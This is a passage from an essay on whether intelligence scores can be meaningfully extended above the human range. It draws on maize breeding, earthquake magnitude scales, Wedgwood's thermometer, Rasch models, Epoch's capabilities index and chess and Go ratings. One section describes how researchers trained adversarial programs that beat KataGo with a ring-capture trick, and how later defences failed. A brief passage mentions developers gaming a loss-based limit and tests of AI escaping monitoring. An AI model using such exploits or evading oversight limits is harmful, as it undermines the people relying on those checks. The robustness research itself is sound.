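The average ear in the high-protein strain was therefore beyond the equivalent of an IQ of 300. Under a normal curve, only about one ear in 10⁴⁰⁰ of the original maize would have had as much oil as the average ear in the later high-oil strain. The breeders reached that average after analysing fewer than 8,000 ears in that strain. Each generation started from the best plants of the one before, so the right combination of genes didn't have to appear all at once. This made rarity in the original population a very poor guide to what breeding could achieve.

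The large numbers had a physical meaning, because chemical analysis found 224 grams of oil in a kilogram of grain from the high-oil strain. The physical unit also limits the scale, since grain can't contain more than its own weight in oil. On the IQ-style scale, Bostrom's 6,455 would correspond to 1.8 kilograms of oil in every kilogram of grain. The strains bred for less oil and less protein also reached limits, making no further progress after generation 76. The high strains lost starch as they gained oil or protein.

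The breeders could measure these changes much better than they could predict them. At three points in the first 50 generations, researchers extended the trends to forecast what would happen next. Leng counts 12 forecasts, of which at least nine were seriously wrong. After 50 generations, for example, the researchers expected the high-protein strain to stay at 19.5 percent protein, but ten generations later it had reached 22.8 percent. They expected the high-oil strain to reach 16.1 percent oil, but it reached only 14.8 percent.

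Leng also tested a standard formula that predicts change by multiplying the strength of selection, the spread of the trait and its heritability (the share of the difference that passes to the next generation). Only 5 of 24 predictions were reasonably accurate, though each covered only ten generations. Hsu's prediction covers a much larger jump, and if it is like these, it could be badly wrong in either direction.

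Leng had more success when he divided oil content into parts. Most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant, so he extended the trends in the germ's size and oil content separately. Using data up to generation 40, he calculated that by generation 60 the germ would make up 26 percent of the kernel and be 50 percent oil. The germ would therefore contribute 13 percentage points to the kernel's oil content, and the rest of the kernel another 1.9. The total of 14.9 percent was almost exactly right, while the standard formula gave 17.2. The method was less accurate for the low-oil strain, and Leng made both calculations after the results were known. They still suggest that knowing how a trait works helps more than extending a trend in its total, but nobody can yet divide intelligence into parts that combine by such a simple rule.

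### Earthquakes too large for the scale

Earthquake magnitude scales had a problem similar to the ceiling of a mental test. In 1935 the American seismologist Charles Richter proposed measuring an earthquake by the largest movement it produced on a standard instrument, adjusted for distance. Each tenfold increase in movement added one unit of magnitude. Seismologists later introduced another scale for distant earthquakes, based on surface waves that take about 20 seconds to complete one cycle.

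Both scales stopped distinguishing between earthquakes above a certain size, a problem seismologists call saturation. In the largest earthquakes, a fault can keep breaking for minutes over hundreds of kilometres, and much of the additional energy goes into slower waves that these scales don't measure. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the Chilean earthquake of 1960 both had surface-wave magnitudes of about 8.3, although the Chilean one was far larger.

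In the late 1970s Thomas Hanks and Hiroo Kanamori developed a replacement based on seismic moment, a physical quantity that multiplies the area of the fault that slipped, the average distance it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. If M₀ is the moment in newton-metres, the new magnitude is

M = (2/3) × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1).

They chose the formula so that the new magnitudes would roughly match the old ones for moderate earthquakes. On the new scale, the San Francisco earthquake has a magnitude of about 7.9 and the Chilean earthquake 9.5. The difference of 1.6 means that the Chilean earthquake had about 250 times the moment. Seismologists can estimate moment from very slow waves, from surveys of how far the ground moved, and from the size of the fault and its slip. When these estimates agree, seismologists have good reason to trust a magnitude of 9.5, even though the older scales could never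 have produced it.

Reworking the old measurements alone could not have repaired the scale. The two earthquakes produced similar readings for 20-second waves, so relabelling those readings couldn't have revealed a 250-fold difference. Similarly, no new formula can separate two AIs that have both reached a test's ceiling.

### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to extend the temperature scale in the 1780s and got it badly wrong. He couldn't measure the heat of his kilns with a mercury thermometer, because mercury boils at 357 °C. Clay shrinks permanently when it gets very hot, so he put small pieces of clay in the kiln and afterwards slid them along a narrowing groove. The further a piece went, the more it had shrunk and the hotter he judged the kiln to have been.

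Wedgwood also wanted to convert his readings to ordinary degrees. His clay began to shrink only at red heat, above the range of a mercury thermometer, so he used a piece of silver to link the two scales. He measured how much the silver expanded at low temperatures, assumed that it kept expanding at the same rate, and compared it with the clay at two higher heats. He then assumed that the clay, too, shrank at a constant rate as the temperature rose. By his calculation, his scale started at 581 °C and each of its degrees equalled 72 °C.

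| Metal | Wedgwood's reading when it melts | His temperature | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 | 2,530 °C | 1,085 °C |
| Silver | 28 | 2,600 °C | 962 °C |
| Gold | 32 | 2,890 °C | 1,064 °C |
| Cast iron | 130 | 9,970 °C | about 1,200 °C |

His melting point for cast iron is well above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,500 °C. He even put silver's melting point above copper's, when it is actually lower.

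Wedgwood's clay was useful for comparing firings, but his conversion depended on two assumptions he couldn't check. Later experimenters measured high temperatures by the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air, and the heat a hot metal gave to ice or water. As the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), these methods gave results reasonably close to each other and far below Wedgwood's. Each method had its own assumptions, but different errors were unlikely to have led them all to similar temperatures.

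### What an IQ of 300 would need

The successful extensions had overlap with the old scale, an independent quantity and agreement between methods. Overlap is probably the easiest of these to achieve for intelligence. Researchers could give any new test to ordinary people and check whether the results match their IQs, at least up to the 150 or 170 that GeneSmith considers possible to validate. But many scales could agree up to 170 and then diverge, as a straight-line conversion and a logarithmic one do.

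Extreme values have a clear meaning for maize and earthquakes because researchers could measure grams of oil and seismic moment without knowing how a case ranked against others. Intelligence tests can count milliseconds, digits and words, but each of these measures something narrower than intelligence. Someone might find a better quantity, as seismologists did, although ability may have no single physical basis comparable to the slipping fault behind an earthquake.

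For the methods to agree, they would have to give the same distance from the average for someone far outside the human range. The usual correlation between subtests doesn't show that they would, only that people who do well on one tend to do well on others. Suppose an enhanced person were 13 SDs above the average in reaction time, digit span and vocabulary, without special training in any of them. An IQ of 300 would then be a reasonable summary of those results, though we still wouldn't know what else the person could do. If the tests instead gave 5, 13 and 40 SDs, the person would be far above everyone else on all three, but no single IQ would describe how far.

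## Can the difficulty of test questions supply true distances?

An IQ score uses only a person's rank, but test answers contain more information. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that many large testing programmes use, is meant to estimate the distances between people's abilities, which ranks leave out. These models calculate the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and the question's difficulty, both placed on one scale. If the steps on that scale are equal, harder questions could extend it beyond the ability of any human.

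### The Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the simplest model of this kind. He wanted comparisons between people not to depend on which questions a tester chose. If Ben's odds of answering one question correctly are three times Ann's, Rasch required them to be three times Ann's on every other question too. (Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75 percent chance of a correct answer.) This can hold for everyone only if the odds equal A/B, where A depends only on the person and B only on the question.

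Psychologists usually take logarithms, with θ = ln A as the ability and b = ln B as the difficulty. If P is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are P/(1 − P), so

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b,

and solving for P gives

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. Someone two units above the question has odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is an 88 percent chance. The odds are the same whether ability θ is 2 and difficulty b is 0, or θ is 102 and b is 100. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale.

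The Woodcock–Johnson tests, an American alternative to the Wechsler tests, already report a score of this kind. An average ten-year-old scores 500. Someone whose score is 20 points above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 90 percent of the time, and someone 40 points above it does so 99 percent of the time.

The model also lets testers find the distance between two questions without knowing anyone's ability. A person's odds of answering the two questions correctly are A/B₁ and A/B₂, so dividing one by the other cancels A. Among people who get exactly one of the two questions right, the share who get the easier one right therefore depends only on the gap in difficulty. If that share is 88 percent, the questions are two units apart. The share should be the same for weak and strong students, and if it isn't, the model is wrong for those questions. *Psychometric Approach*, which describes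 a set of tests for children, calls this property invariant measurement. It allows testers to give different questions to different children and still compare their scores.

The difficulty of test questions provides the best case for extending the scale. In an earlier example, a median person scored 0, the best person 4 and an AI 6, and any other increasing numbers would have fitted the ranking equally well. If these numbers are Rasch abilities, however, the differences between them determine how the odds of answering correctly compare. On any question, the best person's odds are 55 times the median person's and the AI's are 7.4 times the best person's, and relabelling the scores can't change those ratios.

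### Distances from order alone

*Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, showed that when two things jointly produce a result, order alone can sometimes reveal distances. This offers a deeper defence of the Rasch model against the objection that it simply assumes a convenient formula.

How well a person does on a test question depends on the person's ability and the question's ease. If Ben does as well on a hard question as Ann does on a medium one, his lead in ability exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. A tester can use the same gap in difficulty to mark off further equal steps in ability.

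This works only if the results fit together in a particular way. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Ben | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| Cal | 50% | 70% | 80% |

Ben does better on the hard question than Ann does on the medium one, so the step in ability from Ann to Ben is larger than the step in ease from hard to medium. Cal does better on the medium question than Ben does on the easy one, so the step from Ben to Cal is larger than the step from medium to easy. Together, these steps imply that Cal should do better on the hard question than Ann does on the easy one. But Cal gets 50 percent and Ann gets 60. Adding a number for each person's ability to a number for each question's ease therefore can't reproduce the order of these nine results, whatever numbers we choose. The same is true for any other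 percentages in the same order.

Luce and Tukey proved that if the results pass this test and several others, the numbers for ability form an interval scale, with only the zero and the unit left to choose. One of the others requires questions whose difficulties are spaced finely enough to match any gap in ability. To measure a machine's lead over the best human this way, testers would need questions of suitable difficulty across the whole range between them.

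Success rates that follow the Rasch model pass all the tests of order, because they depend only on ability minus difficulty. The model's supporters therefore often describe it as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance.

### Lord's relabelling

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, pointed out in *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1975) that the usual ability scale isn't the only one that fits the data. We can replace every ability θ with A = e^θ and every difficulty b with B = e^b, as long as we also rewrite the Rasch formula as A/(A + B). Each person's chance of success on each question then stays exactly the same.

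Abilities of 0, 4 and 6 then become 1, 55 and 403. The AI's lead over the best person is half the best person's lead over the median on the first scale, but more than six times that lead on the second. Both scales predict the same answers, so no set of answers can favour one over the other.

Invariance also can't show which scale gives true distances, because both scales have it. On the logarithmic scale, the difference between two people is the same on every question, and on the other scale the ratio is. Rasch first wrote his model with ratios. The ratio scale also has a true zero, and "twice as able" on it means twice the odds of a correct answer on every question.

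Conjoint measurement has the same gap, because any results that fit a rule of addition also fit a rule of multiplication. Physicists have an independent reason to call some lengths equal, since they can lay rods end to end, but nobody can join two people of ability 1 to make one of ability 2. So the Rasch model supplies a unit of success on questions, and treating equal multiples of the odds of a correct answer as equal steps in intelligence is a further choice.

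### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell goes further. He has argued since the 1990s that psychometricians assume mental abilities come in amounts and have never properly tested the assumption. People could rank higher or lower in an ability without there being any amount by which they differ. For example, one child can count, another can also add, and a third can also do long division. The third is the best at arithmetic, but there may be no fact about whether learning to add was a bigger step than learning to divide.

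Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004) that item response models do test the assumption, together with others such as the shape of the curve. If the model fits badly, researchers reject the whole model. Physicists also test their hypotheses together. The strict conditions of conjoint measurement, by contrast, are hard to apply to real answers because chance often reverses the order of two close results.

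This is a fair defence of psychometrics as a science, but a good fit doesn't show that ability is a quantity. Michell also describes what he calls the Rasch paradox. Suppose we could remove all the luck and carelessness from a test, so that people always answered questions below their level correctly and always failed those above it. Every success rate would be 0 or 100 percent, and we would know only an order. The distances in the Rasch model therefore come from the randomness in people's answers. It seems odd that we would learn less about how far apart people are if they performed more reliably.

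Even if the randomness is a real feature of how people think, the unit still depends on how erratic the test takers are, and a pocket calculator, unlike a person, is hardly erratic at all.

Many testers also use models in which each question has its own slope, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. One unit of ability might then multiply the odds of success by 2.7 on one question and by 7.4 on another. These models usually fit the data better, but they lack the constant multiplier that made Rasch's unit attractive.

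The distances also depend on the shape of the curve, and some models use the normal curve instead of Rasch's formula. With the usual adjustment of units, both put someone who answers correctly 88 percent of the time two units above the question. At 99.9 percent, Rasch's formula gives 6.9 units and the normal curve 5.3. At one mistake in a million, they give 13.8 and 8.1. Data from ordinary performance can barely distinguish the two, so the choice matters most for takers far above the questions.

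### Perfect scores

A test taker who answers every question correctly has no finite ability estimate. Suppose an AI gets 60 out of 60 on questions of difficulty 0. If its ability were 5, the chance of a perfect score would be 67 percent. At 10 it would be 99.7 percent, and at 20 almost exactly 100 percent. A higher ability always makes a perfect score slightly more likely, so the best-fitting value is infinite.

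A perfect score does give a lower limit, because an AI with an ability below about 3 would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting one. Testers can also get a finite estimate by assuming in advance how abilities vary. If they assume a normal curve with an average of 0, the most probable ability is 3.0 with an SD of 1 and 4.7 with an SD of 3. The AI's test answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed SD.

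Even when a very able taker misses some questions, easy questions provide little information about their ability. A question is most informative when the taker has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. If the taker is five units above the questions, a tester needs about 38 times as many to get the same precision as with questions at the 50 percent level. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in writing a test of 1,000 questions. If they are all equally hard, the test is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

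### Linking one test to the next

Testers can raise the ceiling by adding a harder test, but they have to find out how much harder it is. They usually do this by giving both tests to some of the same takers. Suppose all the questions within each test are equally difficult, and an AI gets 88 percent on the old test and 12 percent on the new one. The AI is two units above the old test and two below the new one, so the tests are four units apart. A stronger AI could link the new test to a third in the same way.

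Nine links like this would span 36 units. With 100 questions in each test, the typical random error in one link is about 0.44 units. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error over the whole chain is about 1.3 units, which is small compared with 36.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. If each AI had seen some of the older test's answers during training, its score on that test would be too high, and every link would be too long. An error of half a unit per link would add up to 4.5 units over the whole chain. If the error were the same for every link, it would only change the size of the unit. But if leaked answers were common for old tests and rare for new ones, a unit at the bottom of the chain would no longer equal a unit at the top.

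The highest links would also have no human test-takers, because people would fail nearly every question. We therefore could not use human results to check whether a unit at that level still means what it does lower on the scale.

### One scale for many benchmarks

AI researchers face these problems already. They test their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a successful benchmark soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems. They assumed that

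score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C−D)),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to average scores instead of single answers. A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Systems don't all have to take the same tests, but there has to be enough overlap, so Ho and colleagues left out any system with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

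The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. If we multiplied every capability and difficulty by ten and divided every slope by ten, the formula would predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit is therefore the gain in capability that multiplies a system's odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by 2.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65 on this scale, and Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81.

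The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. GPT-5's score was 46 percent higher than Claude's before the rescaling and is 15 percent higher after it, so percentage differences between scores mean nothing. The calculation includes no people, so the scores aren't IQs, although they look like them, and 100 isn't the score of an average human.

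A single number describes AI systems fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71 percent of the variation on average. But Claude systems did better than it predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions.

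### From 169 to 174

In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. About a week later, Epoch found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude.

The five-point gain translates fairly clearly into benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7 percent on a set of practice problems for an American mathematics contest, and GPT-5 got 87 percent. The two models are 20 points apart, and their odds of a correct answer differ by a factor of 89, or about three for every five points. On a new benchmark with the same slope, we would expect Claude Fable 5.2 to get about 75 percent if GPT-6 Astra got 50 percent, and about 98 percent if GPT-6 Astra got 95 percent.

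The gain also equals about four months of recent progress, since Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. But the scores are uncertain. The 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and the interval for the older o1-mini is about five points wide.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and thinks that, in theory, ten points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The step from 169 to 174 would then be as large as the step from 119 to 124. This linearity follows from the formula, and Lord's objection applies to it in full. If we replaced every capability with its exponential and adjusted the formula to match, we would get the same predictions, but the step from 169 to 174 would be larger than the step from 119 to 124. Epoch also points out that other things people care about may not be linear in its units. For example,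 when it launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete.

Distances on the index can also change when Epoch adds new data, because it recalculates all the scores together. In a table covering systems up to September 2025, o3 was 7.4 points ahead of o1-mini. In Epoch's later analysis of the trend, the lead was 10.4 points, although neither system had changed.

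This makes it hard to judge whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain in capability nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But when they tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. People also design benchmarks to suit the systems available at the time. The formula can allow for changes in difficulty and slope, but only if the curve for every benchmark has the same basic shape.

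### FrontierMath and the ceiling

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark can go from too hard to too easy. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the available systems scored only 2 percent. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had reached 25.2 percent (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). In Epoch's own data, the version of o3 released the next April scored just 10 percent. Scores depend on the exact system, the problems and how people run the test.

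In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a still harder set. The best system scored about 5 percent. Nobody could tell then how difficult the set was, because a system well below a benchmark scores near zero whether the gap is large or huge. Ho and colleagues suspected that, for this reason, their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of Tier 4 and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported this in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer usefully separate the best systems. A system with twice GPT-6 Astra's odds on each problem would score 98.8 percent on average, and one with ten times its odds would score 99.8 percent. The tier has only a few dozen problems, so all three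 systems could easily get the same score.

Faulty questions can lower the ceiling further. About 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so Understanding AI puts the highest honest score at about 93 percent. A system that scores 93 percent is 2.6 units above the test if we treat 100 percent as the maximum, but 5.2 units above it if we treat 93.5 percent as the maximum.

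The same thing happens with tests that measure performance in hours. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because METR had run out of long enough tasks.

To extend the index past Tier 4, researchers need harder problems that the best systems sometimes fail. They also need systems that score in the middle of the range on both the new problems and some older benchmark. If systems improve so fast that none scores in the middle on both, the link between the old and new parts of the scale will be weak.

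### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text, has no such ceiling in practice. Researchers can compare old and new systems directly on the same text, without a chain of links. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) makes OpenAI's proposal to base common limits on this measure, and he sees training better predictors as the main source of progress in AI.

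In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a system for good results. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives the figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5.

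Kaplan also worries that a limit based on loss would be easy to evade. Developers could make a model's loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, without harming the finished product. To make a system look worse on the index, they would usually have to make the product worse or deliberately deceive. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with the index, direct tests of whether systems can escape monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research.

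The article also reports scores higher than any on Epoch's public list. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These scores are on a different scale from Epoch's 174. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and the profile *Epoch AI* explains that they overlap too little with Epoch's data for direct comparison. Anthropic also tested its own systems with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, which could account for some of Claude's lead.

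Loss and the Epoch index differ on the pace of progress as well as on which systems are better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The Epoch index showed no comparable acceleration, according to 机器之心's summary of the analysis. Progress became seven times as fast in 2026 if equal falls in loss are equal gains in ability, but not if equal gains on the index are. Both measures put most systems in a similar order, but neither comes with evidence that equal steps on its scale are equal gains in ability.

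## What do chess and Go show about ratings above the human range?

Programs have outplayed every human at chess and Go for years, so these games can test whether a scale still works above the human range. According to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, the leading chess program of 2016, Stockfish 8, had a rating of 3,378, and no human had beaten a top program in almost a decade. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, had a rating of 2,833 in January 2025. The two ratings may not be directly comparable, because people earn theirs mostly against other people and programs mostly against other programs.

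### How Elo ratings work

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50 percent. With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64 percent. It rises to 76 percent with a lead of 200 points, 91 percent with 400 and 99 percent with 800. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a test question. Players gain rating points when they score higher than expected and lose points when they score lower.

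### When one side always wins

A few human successes are enough to give a finite rating gap. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, a grandmaster, won one game and drew six against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. He scored 4 of 44 points, so Leela outscored him ten to one, which corresponds to a lead of 400 rating points.

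If Tang had lost every game, the best-fitting lead would have been infinite, like the best-fitting ability after a perfect test score. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford proved that finite ratings exist exactly when, however we divide the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. A draw also satisfies the condition if we count it as half a win for each side. If no human ever wins or draws against an engine, the division into humans and engines fails the condition, and the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite, though the gaps within each group may still be finite.

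A perfect record sets a lower limit on an engine's rating lead. An engine rated about 600 points above its opponent wins 97 percent of its games, so it has about a 5 percent chance of winning a hundred in a row. A hundred straight wins therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the lead is larger than that. A thousand straight wins raise the limit to about 1,000 points, and each further tenfold increase in wins adds about 400.

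### Linking people to engines

Testers can fill the gap with players of intermediate strength, much as they link an easy test to a harder one. Suppose a grandmaster scores 10 percent against a weak engine, which scores 10 percent against a strong one. Each result corresponds to a difference of 382 rating points, so the strong engine is about 763 points above the grandmaster, who should score 1.2 percent against it. These links are easy to make because engines can play thousands of games against each other and testers can weaken an engine by giving it less time.

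The chain works only if ratings mean the same thing at both ends. Elo ratings have no fixed zero, so a pool of engines and a pool of people can have different zero points. Even pools of human players use different scales. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) rates one version of Leela on fast games against titled players, each of which it started at a disadvantage. The same games gave it a rating of 2,582 on the fast-game scale of FIDE (the world chess federation), 2,860 on the scale of the website Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com's.

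Draws make it hard to separate the best engines. The vast majority of games between engines end in draws, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*. If the better of two engines wins 10 games in 100 and draws the rest, it scores 55 percent, a lead of only 35 rating points. Testers can get more wins by starting from openings that favour one side and letting each engine play both sides. If the better engine then wins every game from the favoured side and draws every game from the other, it scores 75 percent, a lead of 191 points. The gap between the same two engines therefore depends on the choice of openings, as well as on the time limit and the computer each engine runs on.

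### Rankings without distances

Linking also assumes that rating differences add up, which may not be true even when the players have a clear order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo ratings can rank such players in the wrong order.

For example, suppose Dora scores 55 percent against both Emil and Fay, and Emil scores 95 percent against Fay. Dora is the best player, because she outscores both of the others. But if each pair plays equally often, Emil collects the most points because he scores so heavily against Fay. The best-fitting Elo ratings put him 77 points above Dora and predict that he will score 61 percent against her, when he actually scores 45 percent.

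Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for consistency, which is how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Their formula multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistency, then turns the result into a chance of winning. On average across a range of games, the formula predicted results between new pairs of players better than Elo did.

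They also examined 4.7 million chess games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. The method showed a consistent order among pairs of chess players who had played each other more than 80 times. The order was less consistent in StarCraft II, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Chess is therefore a favourable case for a single ranking. But a consistent order doesn't show that differences in strength add up, and games between people can't show whether they do across the much larger gap between people and engines.

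### How people learned to beat superhuman Go programs

In some games, strategies can't be consistently ranked by strength. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar cycle involving KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare at high levels of skill in games like Go.

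Researchers trained a program called an adversary only on games against fixed copies of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo would respond to any position, and its training took about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play at a level much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo made 10 million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

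The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

The adversary's score of 97.3 percent against KataGo would normally mean a lead of more than 600 rating points. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can reproduce this cycle, because every player in it would need a higher rating than the next.

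People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one updated version. But after more training, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo searched much more deeply.

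Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first defence was a longer version of the training used by KataGo's developers. A new adversary won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo made 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary won 91 percent of games against a December 2023 version at 512 steps per move, using a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

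In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing as KataGo, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 steps. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, which had the same weakness to rings.

These defeats show that a rating describes results against the opponents a player usually meets. They don't show that people are better at Go than KataGo, which still beats anyone who plays in an ordinary way. KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. A program can therefore be rated far above every human and still have a weakness that people can learn to exploit.

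### Games with missing pieces

In a handicap (or odds) game, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Testers can increase the handicap until people win again, which gives a finite measure of the engine's lead. They can then describe that lead in physical terms, such as a rook, much as maize breeders could describe their progress in grams of oil.

People won some of the early matches against Leela. The Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress) describes how David Navara beat the ordinary version in March 2024 when it played without a knight. A version adapted to handicap games later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, narrowly beat Leela in a match with slower games.

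Leela did much better in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports on a match against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Nakamura won the first game, lost the next two and kept playing for a second win but never got one. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4 percent in 80 games against the same version. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura lost again two months later, this time with Leela missing a rook.

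Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test with 90 minutes per player and prize money for wins and draws. Leela mostly played without a rook, at blitz speed and in up to 12 games at once. In early 2026, Leela gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Several grandmasters scored well below even, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, came out ahead.

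| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3 of 10 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9.5 of 14 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 of 8 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 of 14 |
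| Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 of 34 |

The number of rating points a rook is worth depends on how much time the players have. The Jerusalem results give Leela a rating of 2,321 when it plays without a rook. In blitz, with the same handicap, it scored 75 percent against top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2,714, which gives it a rating of 2,909. The difference of almost 600 points is largely because people play much better when they have more time, as they did in Jerusalem.

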